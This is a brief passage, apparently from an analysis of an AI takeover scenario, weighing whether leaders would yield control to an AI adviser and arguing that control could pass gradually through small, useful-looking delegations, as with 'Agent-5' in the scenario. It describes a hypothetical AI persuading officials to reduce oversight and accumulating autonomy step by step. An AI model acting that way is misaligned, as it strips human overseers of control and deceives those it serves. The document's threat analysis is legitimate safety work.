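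An AI adviser trying to take power would also have to persuade leaders to reduce oversight of it or give it control of important systems, which would take power away from them and their colleagues. Politicians have strong reasons to notice such losses, and their rivals have reasons to point them out. None of the experiments asked participants to give up anything comparable, so the rates at which they followed advice may greatly overstate how often leaders would agree to such requests.

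This is a good reason to doubt that leaders would knowingly hand over control in one step. It is less persuasive if control passes in steps that each look minor and useful, such as letting the adviser draft a budget, choose which reports reach the minister or approve small purchases. Leaders might accept most of these steps even if they would resist the final transfer of power. In the scenario, Agent-5 gains its autonomy gradually, as it proves its value to the administration.
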